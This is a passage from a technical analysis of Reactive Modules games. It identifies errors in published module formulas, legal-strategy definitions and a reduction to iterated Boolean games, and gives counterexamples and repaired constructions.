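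A redundant command can even make the formula unsatisfiable. Suppose a designer adds ⊤ ⇝ x′ := ¬x to toggle. The legal runs stay the same, since x already had to change in every round. But every legal step now fits two commands and every illegal step fits none, so the "exactly one" condition is never true. Since no run satisfies the formula, none can violate a requirement, and every requirement passes the check, including contradictory ones.

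### The repair

It is enough to replace ⊕ with ordinary disjunction in both places:

- INITᵢ = ⋁ INITᵢ(g), over all initial commands g of agent i
- UPDATEᵢ = NONEᵢ ∨ ⋁ UPDATEᵢ(g), over all update commands g of agent i

The proof of Lemma 3's equivalence goes through the rounds in order. At any round t, UPDATEᵢ(g) is true exactly when the guard of g is true in ρ[t] and agent i's variables in ρ[t+1] have the values execᵢ(g, ρ[t]). The assignments determine the variables in ctr(g), and UNCH determines the rest. The disjunction is therefore true exactly when some enabled command produces agent i's values in ρ[t+1], and NONEᵢ covers the default. No two agents share a variable, so their conditions can be checked separately and joined with ∧. Initial commands work in the same way.

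For the two-agent arena, the repaired formulas simplify to

- TH(m₁) = G(¬(x ∧ y) → (Xx ↔ y))
- TH(m₂) = y ∧ G((x ↔ ¬y) → (Xy ↔ y))

Agent 1 may choose freely when both variables are true and must otherwise copy y. Agent 2 starts with y true and must leave y unchanged whenever exactly one of the two variables is true. These two sentences give the whole table of permitted moves for this arena.

The repaired formula is also shorter, with one copy of each command formula instead of a number that grows quadratically. The repair shows that a suitable formula exists, as Lemma 3 claims, so results that rely only on its existence are unaffected. The error affects anyone who implements the formula as printed.

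There appears to be no published correction. The accepted manuscript with the exactly-one operator dates from April 2017, and Gutierrez and colleagues published the article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that July. Gao and colleagues repeat the claim that TH(A) is polynomial in size and true on exactly the legal runs. In *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games*, Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge refer readers to the 2017 article for details of the construction.

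### Every breach shows in a finite prefix

Obedience to a module is a safety property, because any breach occurs within a finite prefix of the run. In TH(m), INITᵢ depends only on ρ[0], and UPDATEᵢ at round t depends only on ρ[t] and ρ[t+1]. If a run breaks the module, then either ρ[0] violates INITᵢ or there is an earliest round t at which UPDATEᵢ is false. In the second case, the prefix ρ[0], …, ρ[t+1] contains the whole breach.

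Every run of toggle that begins with the prefix {x}, ∅, ∅ violates G(x ↔ ¬Xx), because the step from ∅ to ∅ is illegal. The prefix also shows which agent is responsible, since UPDATEᵢ restricts only the next values of agent i's own variables. A monitor can therefore detect breaches while the system is running.

A finite prefix cannot establish that an agent will always obey the module, unless the module forbids nothing after that prefix. For example, after {x}, ∅, {x}, ∅, the agent may keep alternating x or break the rule in the next round.

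### Goals that a finite prefix can satisfy

This asymmetry causes a difficulty in the 2020 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues, where agents have goals in linear dynamic logic on finite traces, or LDLf. A trace is a finite sequence of valuations. LDLf adds regular expressions to temporal logic through two operators:

- ⟨α⟩φ is true at a position if some stretch of the trace that starts there matches the expression α and φ is true where the stretch ends.
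- [α]φ is true at a position if φ is true at the end of every such stretch.

The expressions can use sequence (;), choice (+) and repetition (*). The expression ⊤ matches any single step, so ⟨⊤*⟩φ means "eventually φ" and [⊤*]φ means "always φ", both within the trace.

The regular expressions can express goals that LTL cannot. In a file-sharing example from the paper, client 1 must upload a packet in every other round until its file has downloaded. If u₁ means "client 1 uploads a packet" and d₁ means "the download is complete", the formula is ⟨(u₁; ⊤)*⟩d₁. Client 1 may or may not upload in the rounds between.

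The games still go on forever, so Gutierrez and colleagues define an infinite run as satisfying an LDLf formula if at least one of its finite prefixes does, whatever follows that prefix. A run can therefore satisfy both a formula and its negation. For example, if p is false in round 0 and true in round 1, the one-round prefix satisfies ¬⟨⊤*⟩p and the two-round prefix satisfies ⟨⊤*⟩p.

Under this rule, no LDLf formula can express "always obeys toggle". If some formula φ did, the legal run {x}, ∅, {x}, ∅, … would have a prefix that satisfies φ. Repeating the last valuation of that prefix is a breach, so a run that continues this way is illegal. But it has the same prefix, so it also satisfies φ. The argument applies to any module with a legal run along which a breach always remains possible.

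The obvious attempt, "every step so far has been legal", fails for a different reason. It is true of the prefix containing only the first valuation, because no step has yet taken place. Every run has such a prefix, so every run would count as obeying toggle.

### An automaton for legal runs

One of the two remedies in the 2020 paper keeps the modules outside the goal language. Gutierrez and colleagues build an automaton, a machine that reads a run one valuation at a time and changes state as it reads. Its states are all the valuations and a separate initial state ε, and its current state records the last valuation read, s. When it reads the next valuation v, it moves to v if the agents have enabled commands that together lead from s to v. Otherwise it has no move and rejects the run. All its states are accepting, so it accepts exactly the runs on which it always has a move. It therefore expresses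 the safety property described earlier. Combining this automaton with one for an agent's goal gives an automaton that accepts the legal runs that satisfy the goal.

This verbal description is correct, but the printed rule for later rounds does not match it. For every stored valuation s, the rule evaluates both the guards and the assignments under the empty valuation ∅ instead of s. In toggle, the only update command enabled under ∅ is ¬x ⇝ x′ := ⊤, so the next valuation is always {x}. As printed, the automaton therefore accepts two illegal runs, {x}, {x}, {x}, … and ∅, {x}, {x}, …, and rejects both legal runs.

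Putting s in place of ∅ is not quite enough, because the rule has three further problems:

- It collects only the variables that the chosen commands make true, so a variable that a command does not mention becomes false instead of keeping its value.
- It has no default for an agent without an enabled command. In the two-agent arena agent 1 has none at ∅, so the automaton would reject the legal run {x, y}, ∅, ∅, ….
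- It gives ∅ as the result of an illegal move. This has to mean "no next state". If one reads it as the valuation ∅, which is also an accepting state, the automaton never rejects anything.

A correct rule can reuse the 2017 definitions. When the automaton is in state s and reads v, it moves to v if every agent i has an enabled command g (possibly the default) with execᵢ(g, s) = v ∩ Φᵢ. Otherwise it has no next state. With this rule, the automaton for toggle can move only from {x} to ∅ and from ∅ to {x}, as it should.

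The evaluation under ∅ looks like a notational slip, because the rule's proof executes the commands under ∅ in one direction and under the current valuation in the other. These details come from the 2020 preprint. Gutierrez and colleagues published the journal version in 2021.

The automaton has 2ⁿ + 1 states for n variables, so writing it out in full loses the compactness of the modules. An algorithm can avoid this by generating states only as needed.

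### A quantifier over prefixes

The other remedy extends the goal language. Gutierrez and colleagues allow one quantifier in front of an LDLf formula ψ. An infinite run satisfies ∃ψ if some prefix satisfies ψ, which is the original rule, and it satisfies ∀ψ if every prefix does. Thus ∀ψ is true on a run exactly when ∃¬ψ is false.

"Every step so far has been legal" now becomes useful, because ∀ requires it of every prefix, however long. One detail needs care when translating TH(m). The last round of a prefix has no successor, so a rule about the next round cannot apply to it. In LDLf the formula [⊤]⊥ is true in the last round and nowhere else. If one writes ⟨⊤⟩x for Xx, obedience to the module of agent i becomes

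∀(INITᵢ ∧ [⊤*]([⊤]⊥ ∨ UPDATEᵢ)),

with the repaired versions of INITᵢ and UPDATEᵢ. For toggle this reduces to ∀[⊤*]([⊤]⊥ ∨ (x ↔ ¬⟨⊤⟩x)). Without [⊤]⊥ the formula would require x to be true in the last round of every prefix, since ⟨⊤⟩x is always false there. It would then be false on every run that obeys toggle.

The quantifier lets an agent's goal include obedience to a module, which the automaton alone does not allow. A finite prefix can confirm ∃ψ, but can refute it for good only if every continuation also fails. Any violation of ∀ψ shows up in some finite prefix. Neither form can express GF p, "p is true infinitely often", because every prefix has some continuations on which p recurs forever and others on which p is never true again.

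## Legal strategies and legal strategy profiles

A module formula separates legal runs from illegal ones, but agents choose strategies, which also determine what an agent would do in situations that never arise. A finite-state machine can also violate a module. For example, if an agent's only update command is ⊤ ⇝ x′ := ⊥, one can still build a machine that sets x to true. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define which machines count as strategies for a given module.

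### The two conditions

In the 2017 article, the machine σᵢ = (Qᵢ, qᵢ⁰, δᵢ, τᵢ) reads only the other agents' variables, because its internal state already determines the values of its own. The machine is a legal strategy for module mᵢ when it meets two conditions:

1. Its first output comes from an initial command: τᵢ(qᵢ⁰) = execᵢ(g, ∅) for some g ∈ Iᵢ.
2. Every later output comes from an enabled update command. For every internal state q and every valuation v₋ᵢ of the other agents' variables, let v = τᵢ(q) ∪ v₋ᵢ be the current valuation and q′ = δᵢ(q, v₋ᵢ) the next internal state. Then τᵢ(q′) = execᵢ(g, v) for some command g that is enabled for agent i at v. If no other command is enabled, g is the default.

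(Condition 1 in the article has I₁ × … × Iₙ, a misprint for Iᵢ, since agent i can execute only its own commands.) A strategy profile is legal when each agent's strategy is legal for that agent's module.

Condition 2 covers every input, including moves that the other agents' modules forbid, so an agent must keep to its own module even after another agent has broken theirs. One can therefore check a strategy against its agent's module without knowing the rest of the arena. The check is finite, with 2^k transitions to examine for each internal state if the other agents control k variables. The condition also covers unreachable internal states, but deleting them does not change the machine's behaviour.

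### A machine that complies and one that fails

Gutierrez and colleagues draw three machines for the two-agent arena with commands a1 to a5 and b1 to b4. One machine for agent 1 and the machine for agent 2 together produce the run that repeats {y}, {x, y}, {x}, ∅. This machine for agent 1 has three internal states, and it sets x to false in q⁰ and q′ and to true in q. Command a2 makes its first output legal, and its transitions satisfy condition 2.

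| Internal state | Value of y it reads | Current valuation | Next value of x | Commands with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q⁰ or q′ | true | {y} | true | a4 |
| q⁰ or q′ | false | ∅ | false | none (default) |
| q | true | {x, y} | true | a3, a5 |
| q | false | {x} | false | a5 |

In effect, this is the earlier copying strategy with one internal state more than it needs.

The other machine for agent 1 also has three internal states, r⁰, r and r′, but a single transition violates condition 2. In r′, x is false. If the machine then reads that y is true, it moves to r⁰, where x is false again. But the current valuation is {y}, where a4 is the only enabled command, so x must become true. Condition 2 applies even to transitions that a particular opponent never triggers, so this violation alone makes the machine illegal.

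### The 2020 definition

In the 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues have the machine read the whole valuation, including its own variables. They keep condition 1 but change condition 2. For every internal state s and every valuation v of all the variables, the next output must result from some command in Uᵢ whose guard is true in v. Variables that the command does not mention keep the values they have in τᵢ(s).

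"Every valuation" includes those that contradict the agent's own last output. These valuations never occur in play, but the definition, read literally, still imposes a requirement on them. For example, the obvious machine for toggle has an internal state T that outputs x true and a state F that outputs x false, and it switches between them every round regardless of what it reads. A second machine has the same two states but moves to F if it reads x as true and to T if it reads x as false.

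| Internal state | Valuation read | Next x required by the 2020 definition | Switching machine | Reading machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | {x} | false | false | false |
| T | ∅ (impossible in play) | true | false | true |
| F | ∅ | true | true | true |
| F | {x} (impossible in play) | false | true | false |

The definition rejects the switching machine because of the two impossible cases and accepts the reading machine, although in play the two behave identically.

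An agent can produce the same behaviour under either definition, but may need more internal states under the 2020 one. To convert a machine that is legal under the 2017 definition, one can add a state for each valuation of the agent's own variables and use these states to respond correctly to impossible inputs. The result satisfies the 2020 definition as long as every valuation enables at least one command.

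That proviso matters because the 2020 clause omits the default, as does the automaton rule in the same paper. In the two-agent arena, agent 1 relies on the default at ∅, so no machine can satisfy the clause there, and agent 1 would have no legal strategy. The omission is clearly unintended. Gutierrez and colleagues use almost the same clause in *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games*, where an example has a player guess which side of a coin a casino has chosen. The player's update commands are enabled only every other round, and the diagram of its strategy uses skip in the remaining rounds.

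Both problems disappear if the definition covers only valuations that agree with the agent's last output, v ∩ Φᵢ = τᵢ(s), and allows the default as a command. It then accepts the same behaviour as the 2017 definition.

### A legal run from an illegal strategy

A legal profile always produces a legal run, since every agent's output in every round comes from an enabled command, but a legal run can also come from a profile that is not legal. In the two-agent arena, for example, suppose agent 1 keeps x true in every round, whatever happens, and agent 2 does the same with y. The run is then {x, y}, {x, y}, {x, y}, … Every step of this run is legal, and TH(A) is true on it.

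Agent 2's strategy is legal. Agent 2 may choose freely at {x, y} and must keep y true at {y}, and its own strategy never leads to a valuation where y is false. Agent 1's strategy is illegal. If y became false, the valuation would be {x}, where the only enabled command, a5, requires x to become false, but agent 1's strategy would keep x true. This run never reaches {x}, so examining it cannot reveal the violation.

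Starting with x true and then copying y is a legal strategy that produces the same run as keeping x always true, as long as agent 2 keeps y true. Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, call two strategies of an agent play-equivalent after a given history if they allow exactly the same continuations when the other agents may do anything. These two strategies are not play-equivalent, because they differ if agent 2 makes y false.

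The difference matters when one asks what an agent could gain by deviating, because the answer depends on how the other agents would respond. It does not affect whether a requirement holds on every legal run, because any legal run that machines can generate also comes from a legal profile in which each agent follows its part of the run while the history matches it, and picks any enabled command after a mismatch.

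Suppose agent 1's goal is for x to be true in round 0, and agent 2's goal is for both variables to be false at some point, F(¬x ∧ ¬y). Under the profile above, agent 1 achieves its goal. Agent 2 does not, and changing its own strategy would not help because agent 1 keeps x true forever. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium if it counts as admissible.

With legal strategies, agent 2 can always reach its goal. The run starts at {x, y} or at {y}, and {y} leads to {x, y}. At {x, y}, agent 2 makes y false. Agent 1 either also makes x false, which gives ∅, or keeps x true, which gives {x}, whose only successor is ∅. Agent 2 therefore succeeds by round 3 at the latest, and every equilibrium in legal strategies satisfies F(¬x ∧ ¬y). Such equilibria exist. For example, if agent 1 starts with x true and then copies y, while agent 2 starts with y true and then reverses x, the run begins {x, y},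 {x}, ∅, and both agents achieve their goals. An analyst who tested only TH(A) on the run would wrongly report an equilibrium in which x ∨ y is always true.

The difference also matters when a strategy is reused with new partners. Agent 1's constant strategy follows its module unless its partner lets y become false, in which case the strategy breaks the module one round later.

The 2020 paper contains this mistaken inference. Its procedure for checking whether a profile is an equilibrium first tests whether the run is legal, and in the proof Gutierrez and colleagues conclude from a legal run that the strategies comply with their modules. For an agent that has not achieved its goal, the procedure then looks for a legal run on which that agent succeeds while the others keep their strategies. This search can fail merely because the other agents' strategies respond illegally. Suppose agent 2's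 only goal is F¬y, "y is false at some point", which it can achieve with a single permitted move. Whenever y becomes false, agent 1's constant strategy makes an illegal move in the next round, so no legal run of the required kind exists. The procedure would therefore report that agent 2 cannot improve its position.

The procedure works if every strategy it receives is legal, so it should first check each machine against its own module. The module formula can be used for this check too, if it is tested on more than one run. Apart from unreachable internal states, σᵢ is legal exactly when the repaired TH(mᵢ) holds on every run that σᵢ can produce while all the other variables change freely. For agent 1's constant strategy, these runs include {x, y}, {x}, {x}, …, on which TH(m₁) is false. When Gutierrez and colleagues move modules into agents' goals, they likewise treat TH(mᵢ) being true on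 a run as equivalent to agent i using a legal strategy, which allows illegal punishments.

### Strategies that keep several options open

The machines so far are deterministic, so the inputs they have read determine their next output. Gutierrez and colleagues also define nondeterministic strategies, in which δᵢ returns a non-empty set of possible next states instead of a single state. They compare a deterministic strategy to a controller, which makes every choice, and a nondeterministic one to a supervisor, which rules out unwanted behaviour and leaves the other choices open. A nondeterministic strategy is legal when every option it allows satisfies condition 2.

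Agent 2 in the two-agent arena can use such a strategy to prevent y from staying false forever. The machine has internal states Y, where y is true, and N, where y is false. It starts in Y.

| Current valuation | Agent 2's module allows | The strategy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | Y or N | Y or N |
| {y} | Y | Y |
| {x} | N | N |
| ∅ | Y or N | Y |

The strategy removes one of agent 2's options, that of leaving y false at ∅. Since {x} leads to ∅ and ∅ now leads to {y}, y is never false for more than two rounds in a row. GF y therefore holds on every remaining run, although it fails on some runs of the arena. Agent 2 still has a choice at {x, y}. Two of the deterministic strategies that resolve it are "always keep y true" and "set y to the opposite of x".

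A profile of nondeterministic strategies produces a tree of possible runs rather than a single run. Gutierrez and colleagues use such profiles with goals in Computation Tree Logic (CTL), a temporal logic with operators for "all paths" and "some path" from a state. An agent's goal can then be that a certain outcome remains possible, which a property of a single run cannot express.

This definition changes only the transition function. The machine still has one initial state with one output, so its first move is fixed. Any nondeterministic strategy for toggle therefore fixes the starting value of x and allows only one of the module's two runs. A strategy as permissive as the module would need a set of initial states.

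### Limited memory

Duijf and Broersen distinguish strategies by the information they use. Their models list the actions available to each agent in each state, and a strategy can prescribe only actions from this list, so the models need no separate condition for legality.

- A perfect-recall strategy assigns an available action to every history.
- A memoryless, or positional, strategy assigns an action to every state, regardless of how the system reached it.
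- A uniform strategy is a perfect-recall strategy that chooses the same action after any two histories the agent cannot tell apart.

Finite machines lie between perfect recall and no memory, because they can retain only a bounded amount about the past.

An agent can always obey a module without memory, since the enabled commands depend only on the current valuation. It fixes one initial command and, for each valuation, one enabled update command. But a module can also allow behaviour that requires memory. In the token ring, agent 0 may use the resource for exactly three rounds and then pass the token on, which requires memory because the valuation is {x₀} in all three rounds. Without memory, once agent 0 starts to use the resource, it either stops after one round or continues forever.

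Variables can take the place of memory. In *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games*, Gutierrez and colleagues describe a delayed version of matching pennies in which agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q, and each agent can see only its own variable. With a delay of n, agent 1 wins if p is the opposite of q's initial value in rounds 1 to n − 1 and equal to it in round n. For n = 2, a memoryless agent 1 can win by reversing p in every round if it guesses q's initial value correctly. Gutierrez and colleagues write that such an agent can only keep p constant and therefore never wins, but their definition lets the agent react to its own variable.

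With n = 3, the example requires agent 1 to produce either (false, false, true) or (true, true, false) in rounds 1 to 3. In both cases, agent 1 must first keep and then change the same visible value, which no memoryless strategy can do. A machine with a few internal states can produce either sequence.

### Limited observation

To model agents that see only part of the system, Gutierrez and colleagues add to each module a set Visᵢ of visible variables, which includes the agent's own. The guards and right-hand sides of the module's commands may use only variables in Visᵢ, and the agent's machine reads only those variables. In the coin game, a player who sees the casino's coin can copy it and guess correctly every time. If the player sees only its own coin and whose turn it is, this strategy is no longer available, although the player's permitted moves are the same.

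The restriction on guards ensures that an agent can always tell which moves are legal. Duijf and Broersen similarly require an agent to have the same available actions in any two states it cannot distinguish. Without such a rule, an agent may have no legal strategy. For example, if agent 1 in the two-agent arena could not see y, it could not obey its module, which requires the next value of x to equal the current value of y whenever x is false.

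The extreme case is a myopic strategy, which plays a fixed sequence because its transitions ignore everything the machine reads. "Always keep y true" is a legal myopic strategy for agent 2. Agent 1 has no legal myopic strategy, even if it can see y, because a fixed sequence cannot copy y.

A lemma in *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games*, by Gutierrez and colleagues, states that for any run that machines generate, an agent can switch to a myopic strategy without changing the run. The lemma does not guarantee that this strategy is legal, because the proof has the agent replay its own part of the run without checking legality. In the two-agent arena, the resulting strategy is never legal for agent 1. Where the article uses the lemma to represent an agent's deviations, the strategy can be replaced with a legal one that follows the run while the visible history matches it and otherwise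 chooses any enabled command.

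## Turning rules into goals

A search for equilibria in an arena must consider only legal strategies. Iterated Boolean games have no modules, so every machine is an allowed strategy. Gao and colleagues propose converting games with modules into iterated Boolean games by dropping the modules and adding their content to the agents' goals. Their Theorem 1 states that for every game with modules there is an iterated Boolean game of polynomial size that has a Nash equilibrium if and only if the original game has one. A program that looks for equilibria in iterated Boolean games could then handle games with modules too.

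The theorem is true, but the game constructed in its proof can have an equilibrium when the original game has none. Changing the goals fixes this error.

### The construction

Let G be a game with arena A, in which agents 1 to n have modules m₁, …, mₙ and goals γ₁, …, γₙ. The reduced game H has the same agents and variables, and two extra agents, n+1 and n+2, who control the new variables r and s. Nobody in H has a module. The goals are:

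- for each original agent i: TH(mᵢ) ∧ γᵢ
- for agent n+1: TH(A) ∨ (r ↔ s)
- for agent n+2: TH(A) ∨ ¬(r ↔ s)

TH stands here for the repaired module formula with ordinary disjunction, since the printed one would count some legal runs as breaches.

Each original agent's new goal is to obey its module and reach its old goal. The two extra agents both reach their goals if the run is legal. Otherwise, a game of matching pennies in round 0 decides which one of them does.

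No equilibrium of H can produce an illegal run, because whichever extra agent loses on such a run could win by reversing its own variable in round 0.

This argument depends on deterministic strategies. Matching pennies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so if the extra agents could use them, illegal runs could occur in equilibrium. Najib (2019), in *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, excludes mixed strategies for a related reason: they guarantee that an equilibrium exists, which would make some of the questions trivial. (Nash's theorem gives this guarantee for games with finitely many strategies.)

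### Why the construction needs the extra agents

The goal TH(mᵢ) ∧ γᵢ does not always give an agent a reason to obey the rules. An agent that cannot reach γᵢ legally fails this goal whether or not it obeys.

Suppose agent 1 controls x, its module always sets x to false, and its goal is F x. Agents 2 and 3 freely control p and q, respectively, and their goals are G¬x → (p ↔ q) and G¬x → ¬(p ↔ q). Both of these goals are satisfied if x is ever true; otherwise, agents 2 and 3 are playing matching pennies. In the original game x is always false, so there is no equilibrium.

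Without the extra agents, the reduced game would have an equilibrium. Agent 1's new goal is impossible, because it requires x to be always false and also true at some point. Agent 1 therefore loses nothing by setting x to true, and once it does, agents 2 and 3 have no reason to deviate. The extra agents rule this profile out, because agent 1's illegal move makes them play matching pennies against each other.

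### The half of the proof that holds

One half of Theorem 1 is that an equilibrium σ of the original game yields an equilibrium of H. Agents 1 to n keep their strategies and ignore r and s, while the extra agents can do anything. The run is legal, so the extra agents reach their goals. Any agent that reached γᵢ in the original game also satisfies TH(mᵢ) ∧ γᵢ.

In H, an agent i that missed γᵢ may also use illegal strategies. Suppose one of these produces a run on which TH(mᵢ) ∧ γᵢ is true. Agent i obeys its module on that run, and so do the others, because their strategies respond legally to anything they read. Agent i could then produce the same run in the original game with a legal strategy that follows its part of the run. That strategy would be a profitable deviation from σ, which is impossible because σ is an equilibrium.

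### The half that fails

For the other half of the proof, Gao and colleagues start from an equilibrium of H. The extra agents ensure that its run satisfies TH(A). Gao and colleagues then infer that every agent plays in a way its module allows, and carry the strategies over to the original game.

However, a legal run can come from illegal strategies. An agent in H may avoid deviating only because another agent would respond with an illegal move. In the original game, no agent can make that move, so the deviation may succeed.

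The proof also has a gap, because strategies in H may depend on r and s, which do not exist in the original game. This is easy to fix by including copies of the extra agents' machines in each agent's machine, which can then compute the values of r and s.

### A counterexample

Neither Gao and colleagues nor the 2017 journal article gives the following example, but it is small enough to check by hand. Agent 1 sets x freely. Agent 2 starts with y false and then has to copy the previous value of x:

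```
module copy controls y
init
  :: ⊤  ⇝ y′ := ⊥
update
  :: ⊤  ⇝ y′ := x
```

The formula for this module is TH(m₂) = ¬y ∧ G(Xy ↔ x). Agents 3 and 4 set p and q freely. Only agent 2 is restricted, so TH(A) is equivalent to TH(m₂).

| Agent | Controls | Goal in the original game | Goal in the reduced game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | F y | F y |
| 2 | y | ⊤ | TH(m₂) |
| 3 | p | F y → (p ↔ q) | F y → (p ↔ q) |
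| 4 | q | F y → ¬(p ↔ q) | F y → ¬(p ↔ q) |
| 5 | r | (not in the game) | TH(m₂) ∨ (r ↔ s) |
| 6 | s | (not in the game) | TH(m₂) ∨ ¬(r ↔ s) |

The original game has no equilibrium. Agent 1 can always reach its goal by setting x to true in some round, because agent 2 must then make y true one round later. Every equilibrium run would therefore satisfy F y. On any such run, agents 3 and 4 play matching pennies, and the loser can win by changing its variable in round 0.

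The reduced game does have an equilibrium. Let every agent keep its variable false in every round, whatever the others do. The agents then fare as follows:

- Agent 1 misses its goal, and no change to x would help, because agent 2 keeps y false regardless.
- Agent 2 reaches its goal, since y starts false and always equals the previous value of x.
- Agents 3 and 4 reach their goals because y is never true.
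- Agents 5 and 6 reach theirs because the run is legal.

Agent 2's strategy is illegal because it would keep y false even after x had been true. This does not show in the run because x stays false.

Agent 2's strategy is a non-credible threat, because agent 2 would lose its own goal by carrying it out if agent 1 set x to true. A stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including histories that do not occur. Gutierrez and colleagues list it among the topics for future work.

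It would not fix the reduction. Suppose agent 2's original goal is ⊥, which it can never reach, instead of ⊤. The original game still has no equilibrium, by the same argument as before. In the reduced game, agent 2 fails whatever it does, so it loses nothing by not copying x. Keeping every variable false is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because after round 0 no agent can improve its result, whatever has happened so far.

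### The same gap in the journal article

Gutierrez and colleagues use a similar reduction in their 2017 article, where they call H the "supervised game". Each original agent's goal there is TH(A) ∧ γᵢ, so an agent fails if anyone breaks a module. In Lemma 12, they claim that a profile is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the supervised game, with any strategies for the extra agents. They make the same inference in the proof, from a legal run to legal strategies.

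The lemma fails on the article's own token ring. Each agent's goal is GF¬xᵢ, which means that agent i is outside the shared resource infinitely often. In the original game, an agent inside the resource can always leave after a finite time, and its neighbour must then accept the token. Gutierrez and colleagues correctly conclude that no agent occupies the resource forever in any equilibrium.

In the supervised game, agent 0 can occupy the resource forever. The run is {y₂}, {x₀}, {x₀}, {x₀}, …, and agent 1's strategy is to keep both of its variables false whatever happens. Agents 1 and 2 reach their goals because they are always outside the resource. Agent 0 does not reach its goal, but leaving the resource would not help. If agent 0 passed the token, agent 1's module would require agent 1 to use the resource or pass the token on. Agent 1 would do neither, which would make TH(A) false and therefore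 agent 0's goal false too. An analyst who relied on the supervised game would report that starvation is possible, although the modules and goals together exclude it.

The version by Gao and colleagues gives the right answer for the ring. In that version, agent 0's goal mentions only its own module, so agent 1's refusal cannot stop agent 0 from leaving and staying out. An illegal response does harm only if it affects the deviating agent's original goal, as when agent 2 refuses to copy x.

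The sound half of the proof applies to both reductions, so each reduced game keeps every equilibrium run of the original and may add others. Any requirement that holds on all equilibrium runs of the reduced game therefore holds on all those of the original. But an equilibrium in the reduced game does not prove that the original has one.

### Repairing the goals

The error disappears if agent i's goal becomes

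γᵢ* = TH(mᵢ) ∧ (TH(m₋ᵢ) → γᵢ),

where TH(m₋ᵢ) is the conjunction of the other agents' module formulas. The extra agents keep their goals. Agent i must still obey its own module, but it needs to reach γᵢ only if all the others obey theirs. If another agent answers a deviation illegally, the deviating agent succeeds, so illegal threats no longer deter anyone.

Gutierrez and colleagues use the same formula in their 2017 article for a different problem, realizability, which is to decide whether one agent can guarantee a property φ against every legal behaviour of the others. They solve it in Proposition 8 by testing whether the agent can guarantee TH(mᵢ) ∧ (TH(m₋ᵢ) → φ) when the others move freely. They do not use the formula in the reduction for equilibria, so the proof of that reduction needs to be given in full. H* denotes the reduced game with the new goals.

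Suppose first that σ is an equilibrium of the original game. As before, the agents keep their strategies in H* and the run is legal, so every agent that reached γᵢ also reaches γᵢ*. Now suppose an agent i that missed γᵢ could deviate to a run that satisfies γᵢ*. The others' strategies are legal, so TH(m₋ᵢ) is true on this run, and γᵢ* then requires both TH(mᵢ) and γᵢ to be true. Agent i could produce the same run with a legal strategy in the original game, which contradicts the assumption that σ is an equilibrium.

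For the converse, suppose that τ is an equilibrium of H*. The extra agents ensure that its run is legal. One can turn τ into a legal profile σ for the original game as follows:

1. Each agent i runs its old machine τᵢ, together with copies of the extra agents' machines that supply r and s.
2. As long as the next output of τᵢ is legal, agent i uses it.
3. If τᵢ is about to make an illegal move, agent i abandons it and from then on picks any enabled command.

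The new strategies are legal because of step 3. They produce the same run as τ, apart from r and s, since no agent has to abandon its old machine on a legal run.

It remains to show that σ is an equilibrium. Suppose some agent i misses γᵢ but could reach it by switching to a legal strategy σᵢ′. In H*, agent i misses γᵢ* under τ, because both module formulas are true and γᵢ is false. Let it switch to σᵢ′ there as well, ignoring r and s. There are two possibilities:

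- The other agents' old machines never make an illegal move in response. The run is then the same as in the original game, so it satisfies TH(mᵢ) and γᵢ.
- Some other agent makes an illegal move. Up to that round the two games proceed identically. From then on TH(m₋ᵢ) is false for good, since no later move can undo a breach. Agent i continues to obey its own module, because σᵢ′ responds legally even to illegal moves.

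Agent i reaches γᵢ* either way, so τ was not an equilibrium after all. This contradiction completes the proof.

In the counterexample, agent 1's repaired goal is equivalent to TH(m₂) → F y. Agent 1 can guarantee this goal by setting x to true in round 0. If agent 2 copies x, y becomes true, and if agent 2 refuses, TH(m₂) becomes false. The false equilibrium is therefore gone. For the same reason, agent 0 in the ring succeeds by leaving the resource.

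The repaired game is larger, but still polynomial in the size of the original. The goals of the n original agents and the two extra agents now each include all the module formulas, so with ten original agents the full set appears 12 times, compared with the equivalent of three times in the version by Gao and colleagues. Proposition 13 of the journal article uses Lemma 12 to show that the main equilibrium questions for games with modules are in 2EXPTIME. That upper bound still holds when the repaired goals replace the supervised ones.

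### Removing a move and discouraging it

The counterexample depends on the difference between a rule that an agent cannot break and one that it prefers to keep. A module restricts the agent after every history, whereas adding TH(mᵢ) to the goal leaves all moves available and changes only how the agent ranks complete runs. Nash equilibrium does not require the other agents to want to respond to a deviation as their strategies prescribe.

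The preference is also weak because goals here are all-or-nothing. An agent ranks breaking its module equally with obeying it but missing γᵢ. After one breach, TH(mᵢ) stays false, so the agent has no reason to obey in later rounds. A stronger preference, such as one that puts obedience first, would give agents a reason to obey even when they cannot achieve γᵢ. But it would not remove the equilibrium in the counterexample, because there agent 2 obeys on the equilibrium path and never carries out its illegal response.

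The repaired goals are used to compute the right answer about a game in which illegal moves are impossible. They do not describe realistic preferences. In H*, agent 1's goal is met if agent 2 breaks its module, although in the original game agent 1 only wants y to become true.

In some systems, agents can threaten to break the rules. Suppose an auction requires bidders to take turns. If the auction software rejects every bid made out of turn, a module describes the bidders correctly, and nobody can threaten to bid out of turn. If the software accepts such bids and the organisers fine the bidder afterwards, the threat is real, and it may deter another bidder even if nobody carries it out. The goal TH(mᵢ) ∧ γᵢ, without extra agents, then describes the system more accurately than the module does, and an equilibrium like the one in the counterexample would be a genuine prediction for that system.

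Najib adopts the stricter reading throughout, assuming that every strategy complies with its module. His translation of SRML into the input language of MCMAS preserves this assumption, because an MCMAS agent has no transition for an action outside its protocol. Gao and colleagues instead propose translating to MCMAS through iterated Boolean games, so their method needs the repaired goals.

The reduction preserves the answer to a question about equilibria, but not the game itself. Gao and colleagues stress that iterated Boolean games remain less expressive than games with modules. Any valuation can follow any other in an iterated Boolean game, so the token ring has no direct counterpart.

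### From E-Nash to the existence of an equilibrium

An analyst usually wants to know more than whether an equilibrium exists. E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether a given formula φ holds on some equilibrium run, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether it holds on every equilibrium run. Theorem 2 of Gao and colleagues reduces E-Nash to the existence question by adding another pair of agents that play matching pennies.

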